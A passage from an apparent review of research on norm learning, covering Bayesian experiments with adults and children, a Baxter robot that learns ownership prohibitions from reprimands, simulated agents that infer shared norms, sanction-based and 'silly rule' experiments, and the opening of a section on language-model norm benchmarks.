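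The researchers varied the size of the first group. If the rule covers the whole island, four violators in a row from that group would be a strange coincidence when it makes up 20% of the island, but only mildly surprising when it makes up 80%. The probability of n examples under a hypothesis is (1/size)ⁿ, where size is the share of the population that the hypothesis covers. Four examples therefore favor the narrow rule over the island-wide one by 625 to 1 when the group is 20% of the island, and by about 2.4 to 1 when it is 80%.

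As predicted, adults applied the rule to the other group more often when the violators came from a larger group. They did so 28% of the time when the violators came from a 20% minority, 39% when the groups were equal and 48% when the violators came from an 80% majority. These rates were far higher than they would have been if adults had started out neutral. A neutral learner would have given the wide rule, which covers both groups, a probability of about 0.1%, 6% and 29% in the three cases. Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but start with a prior in favor of rules that apply to everyone.

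The published figures don't fit that conclusion very well. The researchers assume in their comparison that the proportion of wide answers reflects how probable people thought the wide rule was. On that assumption, people would have needed a prior for the wide rule of about 99.6% for the small group, 91% for the equal groups and 69% for the large one. But their prior should have been the same each time, because they didn't yet know which creatures the video would pick out. They seem to have responded to group size much less than the formula requires.

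One possible reason is that the formula treats the four violators as separate random draws, while participants could see that someone had put them together for a video. If people gave the four examples about as much weight as one, a prior between 54% and 70% would fit all the results, including those from an island with only one group. That would be a much milder and more believable preference for wide rules.

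The researchers also tested 120 children aged five to eight over video calls, comparing the group of 20% with the group of 80%. Seven- and eight-year-olds answered much as adults did. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor to the island. When answers that didn't apply the rule even to the group in the video are excluded, these younger children applied it to everyone in 62% of trials when the violators came from the small group and 58% when they came from the large one. This could mean that younger children strongly expect rules to be universal, or that they didn't take group size into account. But when asked to state the rule in their own words, children of all ages who gave a clear answer were somewhat sensitive to group size.

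Other evidence suggests that children sometimes restrict rules to groups. Partington and colleagues describe studies by Steven Roberts and others in which children heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children between three and twelve then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. Some psychologists think that merely learning about two groups leads children to expect separate rules. Partington and colleagues reply that the wording may explain the difference. "Hibbles eat red berries" is a statement about a group, whereas their own video labeled particular violations.

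In the stick experiments, the woman was simply the adult in the room, not a random example of the people a rule covers, and nobody mentioned a group. She would have been there whether the rule applied to her alone or to everyone, so her push gives almost no evidence either way about whom it covers. A child who holds Max to the rule must therefore be relying almost entirely on prior assumptions to conclude that it applies beyond the woman, just as she did to conclude that there was a rule.

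### From adults to three-year-olds

None of these experiments measured whether children assume that a rule exists, which is the assumption that matters most for the stick. Nichols and colleagues gave people examples of rule violations, and Partington and colleagues told them that the island had rules, so participants in both studies could take the existence of a rule for granted. Tan and Ong did ask whether a norm existed, but they asked adults about trays and litter. The 60% in the example is a guess about what a protesting child would need to assume, and isn't based on asking or observing children.

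A model that fit adults' judgments perfectly would not show that three-year-olds calculate anything. Researchers who build such models often say the same about adults. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which uses Bayesian methods to model how people learn what others value, specifies the problem an observer must solve without claiming that the brain performs the same computation. Participants in these studies could also read or follow a spoken scenario, compare possibilities and answer a direct question. The youngest were five, and the five- and six-year-olds judged scope differently from the adults.

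A three-year-old might rely on a simpler habit, such as treating any deliberate and pointless action by an adult as the way it's done. After one demonstration, she would behave exactly like a Bayesian learner with a high prior. The two would differ once other people began to act otherwise. The Bayesian learner would lose confidence each time someone who should know the rule ignored it, but a child with only the habit would have no reason to. The experiment with five puppets comes closest to testing this, but those children had also heard the adult call the action "daxing", so they had more information than the demonstration alone. A better test would have children watch a second adult either repeat the first adult's action or calmly do something else before Max's turn.

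## A Baxter robot that learns a prohibition from one reprimand

A learner that watches one silent push has to supply most of the norm itself. The task is much easier if someone says "No, that's mine!", because the learner then knows that there is a rule, what it forbids and why. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gave a robot this easier task. The system was an early one, and the researchers write that nobody had yet applied norm learning to ownership.

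Ownership is a useful test of norm learning because a robot has to learn both who owns what and which actions that ownership allows or forbids. A trash-collecting robot should throw out an empty soda can but not a full one or a treasured photograph, and nobody can list in advance how to treat every object.

### One reprimand at a table of blocks

The researchers filmed their system running on Baxter, a two-armed robot, at a table with colored blocks. According to Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff*, Tan first played with only the red blocks, then told the robot to throw everything away. When it reached for a red block, Tan said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot stopped, then cleared away everything except the red blocks.

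The system concludes from those words that the block belongs to Tan, that the robot must not throw this block away, and that it must not throw away things that belong to Tan. None of these conclusions is about the other red blocks. The robot left those alone because it predicted that they were Tan's too, so it generalized mainly by guessing who owned what. If one of the red blocks had been trash, the robot would have left it on the table despite having learned the right rule.

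Brawer then told the robot to throw away a red block. It answered, "Sorry, I am forbidden to throw it away if it is owned by Xuan," using Tan's first name. When Brawer claimed that the block was his alone and repeated the order, the robot threw it away. This was consistent with the rule it had learned, which protected only Tan's belongings. But the robot also accepted Brawer's claim without question, and someone stealing the block could have made the same claim.

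In another scene, the robot learned a more general rule from several examples. It already knew who owned the blocks. People forbade it to pick up three blocks that had owners and allowed it to pick up one that didn't. It concluded that it must not pick up anything that belongs to someone, and refused when asked to pick up another of Tan's blocks.

### What the robot stores

The system stores general rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means that the robot must not throw away anything that someone owns. Conditions can also refer to a color or an area of the table. Rules can only forbid actions. Unlike the children who corrected Max, the robot treats any action as allowed unless a rule forbids it.

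Alongside the rules, the system keeps permissions for particular objects, such as a ban on throwing away one wallet. Some of these are exceptions, as when Blake might let the robot handle all his things except a favorite pencil. The robot also uses the permissions as examples to work out general rules.

The system stores the probability that each object belongs to each person. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 100%, because people can own things jointly. Suppose the robot stores a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows. The rule against throwing away owned things then applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75, and the robot leaves the wallet alone if that value is above a threshold the user sets.

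Some of these probabilities come from people's claims. The system compares unclaimed objects with claimed ones by position, color and how recently each person touched them. It could connect the remaining red blocks with Tan this way.

### How it changes its rules

Tan and colleagues wrote four procedures for changing the rules, one for each kind of instruction:

- **Someone forbids an action on one object.** The robot starts with the emptiest rule, which forbids the action on everything. It adds conditions to exclude objects on which people have allowed the action, while making sure that the rule still covers the new object.
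- **Someone allows an action that a rule forbids.** The robot looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers this object and as few forbidden ones as possible. It subtracts that part and keeps the rest.
- **Someone states a general prohibition.** If the rule would cover objects on which people have allowed the action, the robot narrows it before adopting it.
- **Someone states a general permission.** The robot narrows it to avoid objects on which people have forbidden the action, then subtracts it from every existing rule.

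In each case, the robot makes the change only if the result conflicts with few enough of the examples it has stored.

In an invented example, the robot knows that it may throw away a blue block that has no owner. Someone then forbids it to throw away a red block that belongs to Tan. The robot starts with the rule "forbid trash", which wrongly covers the blue block, so it needs to add a condition. The conditions "if it is red", "if it belongs to Tan" and "if it belongs to anyone" all fit the two examples equally well.

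Suppose the robot chooses red as the condition, and someone then allows it to throw away a red block that has no owner. The robot finds the narrower rule "forbid trash if it is red and has no owner", which covers this block and no forbidden one, and subtracts it from the first rule. This leaves "forbid trash if it is red and belongs to someone", which is correct for all three blocks but would still let the robot throw away a blue block that belongs to Tan. If someone forbids that as well, the robot starts again from the empty rule. It can no longer use either color as the condition, because it has permission to throw away a block of each color. If it now chooses "if it belongs to anyone", the older rule becomes redundant and the system deletes it.

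Because the robot starts from the widest rule, a single ban could stop it from throwing anything away if it has no allowed objects on record. In that case, "forbid trash" makes no mistakes, and adding a condition would not improve the score. Starting from the widest rule is the reverse of the size principle, which favors the narrowest rule that fits the examples.

The robot treats stated rules more cautiously. A person who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it, so the robot may narrow the rule. It does not widen the rule, because the speaker almost never means "Don't touch people's stuff!" The robot's first rule therefore protected Tan's belongings but not Brawer's. Tan and colleagues justify both choices with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, according to which people say as much as the listener needs and leave out what the context makes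 clear.

### A new rule or an unknown owner

Suppose the robot knows that it must not throw away things people own, and someone stops it from throwing away a bottle it thought nobody owned. Either somebody owns the bottle, or there is a rule about bottles that the robot hasn't learned.

To infer an owner, the system applies Bayes' rule:

P(owned by A | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned by A) × P(owned by A) / P(forbidden)

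The robot calculates the probability of a ban from the rules it already has. If it knows of one possible owner and gives a 30% chance that the bottle is hers, its only rule predicts a ban with probability 0.3. If the bottle is hers, the ban is certain. After the reprimand, the probability that the bottle is hers is therefore 1 × 0.3 / 0.3, or 100%. Any starting probability above zero would give the same answer, because the formula does not allow for rules the robot doesn't know. If the robot also had a rule against throwing away anything green, and the bottle was green, the ban would be certain whoever owned it, and the probability that it was hers would stay at 30%.

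Ideally, the robot would consider new rules and new beliefs about ownership together. That requires a prior over rules, and Tan and colleagues had no principled way to choose one, so they used a cutoff. The robot looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with the rules it has. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about ownership.

This makes the robot slower to learn from individual bans as it gains experience. A single conflict makes it look for a new rule when it has fewer than ten permissions on record, but it needs six conflicts when it has 50. If the household has started recycling bottles, a robot with a long record will at first conclude that somebody owns them. People can avoid this by stating the rule, but they first have to realize that the robot has misunderstood them.

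### How well it learned

The measured results come from simulations with 20 blocks and three people, each of whom owned five blocks. The other five had no owner. The hidden rules forbade throwing away anyone's blocks, picking up the second person's blocks and collecting red blocks. Tan and colleagues told the robot what it could do with all, half or a quarter of the blocks and averaged the results over 100 trials. (The article's text gives the middle amount as 75 percent, but its table gives one half.)

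| Permissions provided | Accuracy / F1, owners known | Accuracy / F1, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.889 / 0.840 |
| Half | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.842 / 0.724 |
| A quarter | 0.787 / 0.523 | 0.761 / 0.519 |
| No learning, everything allowed | 0.583 / 0 | 0.583 / 0 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules correctly predict whether the robot may act. F1 combines the share of predicted bans that are real with the share of real bans that the rules predict. F1 is zero if the robot never predicts a ban. In the right-hand column, the robot was only 40 to 80 percent certain who owned each block.

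The accuracy for a quarter of the permissions is only slightly higher than a robot could reach without learning any conditions. The hidden rules forbid throwing away 15 of the 20 blocks, but on average they forbid picking up only five and collecting only five. A robot that always refused to throw blocks away and always agreed to the other two actions would therefore score 0.75. The learned rules scored 0.787, or 0.761 when the owners were uncertain. Their F1 of about 0.52 is a clearer improvement, since the simple policy would average about 0.29.

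With a quarter of the permissions, the robot has only five examples for each action. About one time in four, none of the five blocks would be red, so the robot could not learn the rule against collecting red blocks. About one time in five, none would belong to the second person.

Even rules that predicted well often differed in meaning from the real ones. When the researchers inspected the learned rules, they found that these generally resembled the real ones if the robot knew the owners and had at least half the permissions. With less or noisier information, they often differed considerably, because many rules fit a few examples. The simulation also placed each person's blocks close together and the unowned ones in the middle of the workspace. A rule against throwing away anything outside the middle could therefore predict almost as well as a rule about ownership, but it would fail once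 somebody moved their blocks.

In a harder test, the robot had to collect or throw away all the blocks it was allowed to, without knowing the rules or who owned them beforehand. The researchers corrected each mistake and, where a rule depended on ownership, also named the block's owner. The robot made about 6.3 mistakes in each task. Without learning, it would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away.

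This is an improvement, but the count gives all mistakes equal weight, even though leaving trash on a table is much less serious than throwing away somebody's belongings. A robot that refused to throw anything away would have been useless, yet it would have made only five mistakes in the second task, one for each unowned block.

In these tests, the robot also took the lack of a correction as confirmation that it had been right. That works when an instructor reports every mistake. In a home, where people often don't mention things they dislike, the robot would record many unwelcome actions as allowed.

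The collecting task also shows that the robot could follow the rules while knowing little about who owned what. By the end, its rules were 97.5 percent accurate, compared with 34.4 percent for its beliefs about ownership. The only relevant ownership rule concerned the second person's blocks, so nobody had told the robot which blocks belonged to anyone else.

These tests mostly measured what the robot could work out from many permissions, and none measured how well it learns from one reprimand. The evidence for learning from a single sentence is the filmed scene, which shows that the system can do it but not how often it would get the rule right. Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher who was not involved, told Science News that the work was a good "first stab" but that whether it would scale to more realistic settings was an open question.

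### How this differs from what the children did

The robot learns from words and permissions, whereas the children with the snail shell had only seen an adult do something. If Tan had silently put the red blocks in a drawer, the robot might have inferred that they were Tan's, but it would have learned no rule. Because someone always tells the robot that an action is forbidden or allowed, it never has to infer whether a norm exists, which the children needed a strong prior to do. The researchers list inferring norms from how people treat objects and each other as future work.

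The robot's rules also apply only to itself. It refuses to throw away Tan's block even when Brawer orders it to, but it cannot represent the idea that Brawer shouldn't throw the block away either. It therefore learns something closer to a standing order than to a norm. A child who corrects Max is applying the rule to someone else, if her words mean what they seem to.

The robot also has no direct way to represent a requirement. To learn that people must push with the flat end, it would need a separate ban on every other way of pushing. But it has an advantage over a child who has seen a single demonstration, because it can record an exception and subtract it from the rule, while the child has to find out for herself whether the rule has any exceptions.

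### What later systems have changed

Later robots need less help finding out who owns what. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, built a system that watches people use objects over a long period and infers the owners without being told. It gives more weight to someone repeatedly drinking from a mug than to someone standing near it, and it can answer that an object is shared or that the owner is unknown. On a synthetic record of one day in an office, it answered all the ownership questions correctly, compared with a third when it could not consult records of people handling objects. *Whose Is This?* (2026) describes a system that estimates ownership from a person's background and history of use, and asks when it is uncertain. Both systems could help a robot judge a claim like Brawer's, but neither learns what ownership forbids.

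Other researchers have studied how broadly a correction should apply. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which uses a language model to widen corrections as well as narrow them. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the laptop to the things the robot should avoid, extends this to all electronics, and drops features of the scene that no longer seem relevant. The Baxter system would not have extended a stated rule this way. Extending the rule saves the owner from mentioning the phone as well, but it relies on assumptions built into the language model about what people usually want, and an owner might care only about the laptop.

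A robot that knows what people usually want may also fail to act on it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three planners built on large AI models ordinary tasks in simulated scenes, some involving other people's belongings. When norms were not mentioned, the planners reached their goals in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the relevant norm in only 24.7 percent. They did better when reminded of the norm, which suggests that they often overlooked norms they could follow. The Baxter system knows far fewer norms, but it checks its permissions before every action.

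*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing prior most directly. In its example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and someone says "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. The system starts with about 1,800 possible rules, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities after every verdict. Each verdict raises the odds of a rule that predicted it, relative to one that didn't, by a factor of 19. The laptop rule and the edge rule both predicted the objection, so their relative odds stay the same. If the laptop is later moved to the middle of the table and the person accepts a glass in the original spot, the odds shift toward the laptop rule by the same factor.

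The system combines these rules with a simpler learned predictor and a memory of past verdicts. When a situation is nearly identical to an earlier one, it uses the remembered verdict. It doesn't have to wait until 10% of its permissions conflict. In tests on 150 simulated sites where every situation was new, an acceptable action earned one point and a wrong one lost one. The system scored 0.564 per job, compared with 0.490 for memory alone and 0.864 for a system given the true rule.

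But the researchers chose the prior themselves. It spreads probability evenly over families of rules that they wrote by hand, and is not based on evidence about which rules households have. Asking people how likely a norm is, as Tan and Ong did, might be a better starting point. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their system does not recover reliably when a rule changes without warning. In one set of simulated robot trials, it completed 21 of 30 jobs after such changes, with nine wrong actions, while a language-model agent with its own memory and notes completed 23, with four.

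There has been less progress on rules that bind other people. In *LUDIUS*, a set of simulated household episodes by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. The robot passes only if it moves the cup out of her reach, so refusing to hand it over isn't enough. This tests whether a robot will prevent someone else from doing something harmful, but not whether it can learn a norm for other people from one correction. Tan's later work, *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), studies norms that a whole group shares. Agents in simulated communities infer these norms from what the others do, without waiting for a reprimand.

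## Simulated agents that assume a community shares its norms

A learner that watches people without instruction must make assumptions about why they act as they do. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan had simulated agents assume that everyone in a community may be following the same norms while otherwise pursuing their own interests. They cite the daxing experiments and other studies of three-year-olds as examples of the fast, flexible norm learning they wanted to model.

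### Apples, a river and territories

The agents live in a small two-dimensional world adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments from the AI company DeepMind. They earn a point for each apple they eat and lose a hundredth of a point for each action. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as a river fills with dirt. A group that eats everything and never cleans the river soon has little left to eat. Colored areas mark each agent's territory, but nothing physically keeps the others out. Each agent also looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply to only one of these roles.

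A prohibition consists of a type of action and a result that the action must not have. For example, agents must not move onto a square if it holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30 percent dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Unlike the Baxter robot, these agents can learn obligations as well as prohibitions, and they expect others to follow the same norms.

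The researchers generated 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) by combining features of this world. Some would be useful, such as leaving an apple alone when few others grow around it. Others are pointless, such as never moving while facing east. A newcomer has to work out which of the 68, if any, the other agents follow.

### Restraint as evidence

Suppose an agent walks past an apple in its neighbor's territory. It gives up a point by doing so, which makes sense if there is a norm against taking the apple but not otherwise. An action against self-interest is therefore evidence of a norm, much as an awkward way of moving an object is.

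Oldenburg and Tan use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence is:

Pₜ₊₁(N | h, s, a) = π(a | h, s, N) × Pₜ(N) / Pₜ(a | h, s)

N is a set of norms the community might have, s is the current state of the world, h is everything that has happened so far, and a is what the other agents do next. Pₜ(N) and Pₜ₊₁(N) are the observer's prior and posterior for N. The term π(a | h, s, N) is the probability that the others would do a if N were the community's norms. Pₜ(a | h, s) is the average of that probability over every possible set of norms, weighted by their priors.

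To estimate π, the observer works out how the others would plan. It gives each available action a value, which includes future apples and a one-point penalty for breaking a prohibition. It assumes that agents choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to that value, so they usually but not always choose the action with the highest value.

In a simplified example, an agent can take an apple for one point or leave it for nothing. Without a norm against taking the apple, the agent takes it 73% of the time and leaves it 27% of the time. With the norm, the penalty cancels out the point, so the agent leaves the apple half the time. Seeing the agent leave it therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 1.9. Newcomers in the simulation initially give each candidate norm a 5% probability, so one act of restraint would raise this to about 9%, and it would take ten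 in a row to pass 95%. Newcomers therefore need more than one demonstration, but they gather evidence quickly because they see every other agent act at every step.

The agents simplify the calculation in two ways. They update their belief in each norm separately, as if it were the only one, because the 68 candidates can form about 300 billion billion different sets. They also assume that everyone else already knows the norms for certain, so they don't have to infer what each of the others believes. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that the others may be unsure too.

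The 5% prior is low for any one norm, but it applies to each of 68 candidates. If they are independent, a newcomer expects three or four norms and is about 97% sure that at least one exists. As with the children who protested, much of what the agents conclude depends on expecting a norm before they see anything.

The researchers also define a norm as something that agents comply with almost all the time, which is only a regularity by the definition used here. The "ought" comes from a penalty they add, which lowers an agent's own reward when it breaks a norm it believes in. The model therefore can't help decide whether a child who corrects Max is thinking about what people should do or only about what they usually do.

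### Acting while unsure

Oldenburg and Tan tried two ways for an agent to decide which norms to follow when it is uncertain about them. With a threshold, the agent follows every norm it considers at least 95% probable and ignores the rest. With sampling, it regularly draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities and follows that set until the next draw, so it would follow a norm it considers 30% probable about 30% of the time.

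The threshold makes behavior steadier, which is useful when violating a norm has serious consequences. Sampling lets agents try out norms they are unsure about, but these norms may not exist. A newcomer that has seen nothing yet follows an average of three or four of the 68 candidate norms at any time.

### What newcomers learned, and what they made up

In the first experiment, a newcomer using the threshold spent 300 steps with three experienced agents who were certain of five norms, and it learned most of them. It did worst on the farmers' duty to pay a cleaner in apples, which it considered only 40% probable on average at the end. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, and newcomers often took this difficulty as a sign that there was no such norm.

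The researchers repeated this with fewer norms in force, running each condition 13 times. They measured how many of the real norms the newcomer accepted, and how many of the norms it accepted were real.

| Norms in force | Real norms accepted, after 75 steps | Accepted norms that were real, after 75 steps | Real norms accepted, after 300 steps | Accepted norms that were real, after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
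| 1 | 9% | 15% | 57% | 6% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% | 82% | 12% |
| 3 | 37% | 24% | 83% | 18% |
| 4 | 36% | 35% | 83% | 22% |
| 5 | 25% | 47% | 83% | 32% |

Newcomers that watched longer found more of the real norms, but a larger share of the norms they accepted was false. Judging from the averages, a newcomer to the community with five norms ended up with about 13, of which roughly four were real.

Some of these errors are harmless. For example, if cleaners must clean the river when it is 30 percent dirty, an agent may also learn a separate norm that they must clean it at 40 percent. Agents learn such redundant norms because they consider each norm separately, without checking whether another norm already explains what they observed.

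Other errors are true overgeneralizations. Some newcomers concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, which kept it from getting that dirty, and the newcomers mistook this for obedience to a rule. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Assuming that norms are shared encourages this mistake because it leads a learner to explain common behavior by a rule when the circumstances might explain it just as well.

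Even so, the group collected more apples in total with the five norms than without any, and fewer of its fields dried out. Most of the gain seems to have come from the duty to clean the river, since the ban on eating apples where few were left had little effect.

### Learning from sanctions instead

Oldenburg and Tan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error. One system they compare theirs with is from *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021). Its agents can zap each other, and all of them can access a record of who zapped whom and in what situation. Each agent learns from the record to predict what the group will punish. It gets a bonus for punishing what the group would punish and a penalty for punishing anything else. The researchers trained the part that makes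 these predictions for 50 million steps, then froze it.

The gap is enormous, but the two systems solve different problems. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents started with only raw images and had to learn how to find food and aim a zap. They also had to create norms, because they had no experienced group to learn from. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomers started with a reasonably accurate model of their world, saw everything the others did and chose from a list that contained all the right answers. Oldenburg and Tan took the step counts from other articles and did not run a sanction-based system in their own world. The comparison therefore shows how much less experience a learner needs when it starts with a lot of knowledge, but not how much of that reduction comes from assuming shared norms. Oldenburg and Tan's agents also need more computation per step.

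Leaving out sanctions also has a drawback. Oldenburg and Tan point out that a sanction gives an agent both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply. Their agents didn't need the reason, because the researchers had built in a penalty for violations, but the evidence would have been useful. If the others had rebuked farmers who failed to pay, a newcomer could have distinguished a norm that is hard to follow from the absence of a norm.

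### When the experienced agents die

Oldenburg and Tan gave six agents limited lifespans and staggered ages to test whether norms outlast the agents who know them. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. Whenever an agent died, a newcomer with the same role and the usual 5% priors replaced it. All the agents chose norms by sampling, drawing again every ten steps.

The limit on eating apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because everyone followed it and a newcomer could learn from all five of the others. But groups did not reliably pass on the obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as in the first experiment, and they eventually forgot all the obligations they had started with. Only two agents had each role, so a new cleaner had just one other cleaner to learn from.

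Sampling probably made this worse. An agent that has started cleaning the river gives up if the obligation is missing from its next draw. If an agent is 80% sure of an obligation that takes three draws to fulfill, the obligation will appear in all three only about half the time. The others then see less cleaning than they would expect if the norm existed, so they become less sure of it and clean less.

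### How agents can create a norm by watching each other

The same process can also create norms. Oldenburg and Tan put three newcomers together without any experienced agents, so there were no existing norms to learn. The newcomers sampled norms every 15 steps, and within 300 steps they had often become convinced of the same ones.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 95% sure of a norm and the third is 1% sure, the ordinary average is 64%, but the geometric mean, which is low if any one belief is low, is only 21%. The ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric mean rose sharply later, so the last doubters had become convinced. But the published curves show only the five strongest norms among those that ended above 95%, so they don't show how often the agents reached agreement.

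Many of the new norms were useless. A ban on moving when the river was more than 55 percent dirty emerged in 8 of the 13 runs, and a ban on moving while facing east emerged in 6. The appendix prints these frequencies as 0.61% and 0.46%, which only make sense as fractions of 13 runs. A useful duty also emerged in 8 runs, requiring egalitarians to clean the river once it was more than 30 percent dirty.

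The agents' assumptions suggest how this could happen. One newcomer happens to try out the ban on moving while facing east. The second sees it stand still, assumes it knows the norms, and takes this as evidence of the ban. The second is then more likely to try the ban itself, which the first also takes as evidence. Neither has learned anything about the community, because each is watching someone who is also guessing. A puppet who doesn't know the norm likewise gives a child no evidence about it, but these agents can't allow for each other's ignorance.

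The apple example suggests why only some norms spread. If agents behave as observers expect, each apple left alone multiplies observers' odds that the norm exists by about 1.9, and each apple taken multiplies them by about 0.7. On average, belief then fades when agents try the norm less than about half the time and grows when they try it more often. A norm that starts at 5% needs luck to get that far, but some of the 68 candidates may have it.

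This explanation goes beyond what the experiment shows. Oldenburg and Tan describe agents as bootstrapping norms from each other's actions, but they did not compare these agents with ones that allow for each other's uncertainty, which would show how much the false assumption contributes. Some of the norms may have another source. In the first experiment, the river's behavior led newcomers to infer a ban on moving when the river was very dirty. The ban on moving while facing east is better evidence of mutual inference, though the layout of the world might also have played a part. The researchers also say that groups can converge from differing beliefs, but these newcomers apparently all started with the same 5% belief in every norm, so any differences developed later.

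The model defines a norm by compliance, so once everyone follows the new norm, believing in it is no longer a mistake. A child who invents a way to play with a toy and corrects a newcomer is in a different position, because other people may never accept her rule. Everyone's compliance also makes the agents' original error harder to detect, because an agent that checks its belief against what the others do will find that it was right, even though nobody would have followed the norm if they had not all misread each other.

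Oldenburg and Tan attribute the useless norms mainly to the built-in penalty for violations, which keeps agents obeying whether or not a norm does any good. They show that a high enough penalty can make any norm stable once agents believe in it strongly enough. They expect that agents which weighed whether to comply would end up with better norms.

Groups can also settle on a bad norm through sanctions. In one of Vinitsky and colleagues' games, half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Each color grew faster the more of it there was, so the group gained by planting a single color. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. The researchers explain that if agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't contribute, they learn to approve of planting blue and keep doing it.

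### A pointless taboo that helped

A norm with no direct use can still have indirect benefits. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, call such norms "silly rules" and tested what happens when a group has one alongside a useful rule. (This is Raphael Köster of DeepMind, not the Köster who studied infants.)

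The useful rule is a food taboo. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, gather berries of 24 colors for four points each. One color is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts getting one point per berry instead of four. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it can't easily tell which one poisoned it. People face similar problems. In parts of Latin America, cooks add ash to maize because it is traditional, and few can explain that this helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents a serious disease.

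Agents can also punish each other with a beam, which makes the user lose 20 points and the target lose 35. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the others see it change color. Hitting a marked agent earns the punisher 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The researchers compared populations with no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both that berry and a harmless one.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When eating it was taboo, they learned first to punish marked agents and then to avoid the berry that got them punished. They learned both things faster when a harmless berry was also taboo. The harmless berry produced more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at spotting and hitting a marked agent, a skill that is the same whichever berry the offender ate. Later in training, agents with two taboo berries ate fewer taboo berries in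 total than agents with only one.

To measure the overall benefit, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo to 15 with two. The populations with two taboos collected significantly more points in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = .0005, .003 and .022), though the sixth-period difference is not significant after correction for ten comparisons. The fourth-period difference is large, at about 1.4 standard deviations, as inferred from the published test.

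The researchers also placed single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more readily early in training avoided the poison better later (r = −.86). The link was weaker among populations with both taboos and could be due to chance (r = −.46, p = .085), perhaps because nearly all of these populations punished often.

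### What the taboo cost

Every punishment lowers the group's total score. When an agent punishes a marked agent, the target loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15, so the group loses 20. A poisoned agent loses three points on each berry it eats, so one such punishment lowers the group's total about as much as a poisoned agent eating seven berries. If the punishment is for eating the harmless berry, the group gets only practice in return. Punishing an unmarked agent lowers the group's total by 55 points.

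The benefits of the practice outweighed its drawbacks only for a while. Agents with both taboos kept avoiding the poison better, but they had no significant advantage in total points during the last four periods. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the article, says that such drawbacks weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world. One benefit may last longer, since *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) reports that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while those with both did not.

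The 2020 preprint also tested how the benefit varied with the setting. It tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect. But the pattern was uneven, and the benefit was greatest with eight agents, the number used in the main experiment. The researchers did not compare the silly rule with other ways of giving agents practice, so a second useful rule might have worked just as well without the waste.

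The experiment also gave the silly rule advantages that an invented norm would not have. The environment marked everyone who broke the rule and rewarded anyone who punished them, so agents never had to infer that the rule existed or persuade others to accept it. Oldenburg and Tan, citing earlier work on silly rules, suggest that some of their agents' useless norms might help stabilize the useful ones. But their agents never punished anyone, so following useless norms could not give them practice at enforcement. An agent that follows a useless norm, such as not moving while facing east, collects fewer apples.

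## Language-model agents facing hidden norms: the NormGym benchmark

The newcomers in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* chose from a list of 68 possible norms. An agent built on a large language model has no such list and has to put the rule into words itself. It has also learned many human norms from its training text, so if it follows a norm in a familiar setting, an observer can't tell whether it learned that norm there or during training.

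### Norms the models already know

Most tests of how language models handle norms use familiar norms. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday situations. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. The model chooses the most appropriate of five next actions, then the best reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. These were 2025 models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

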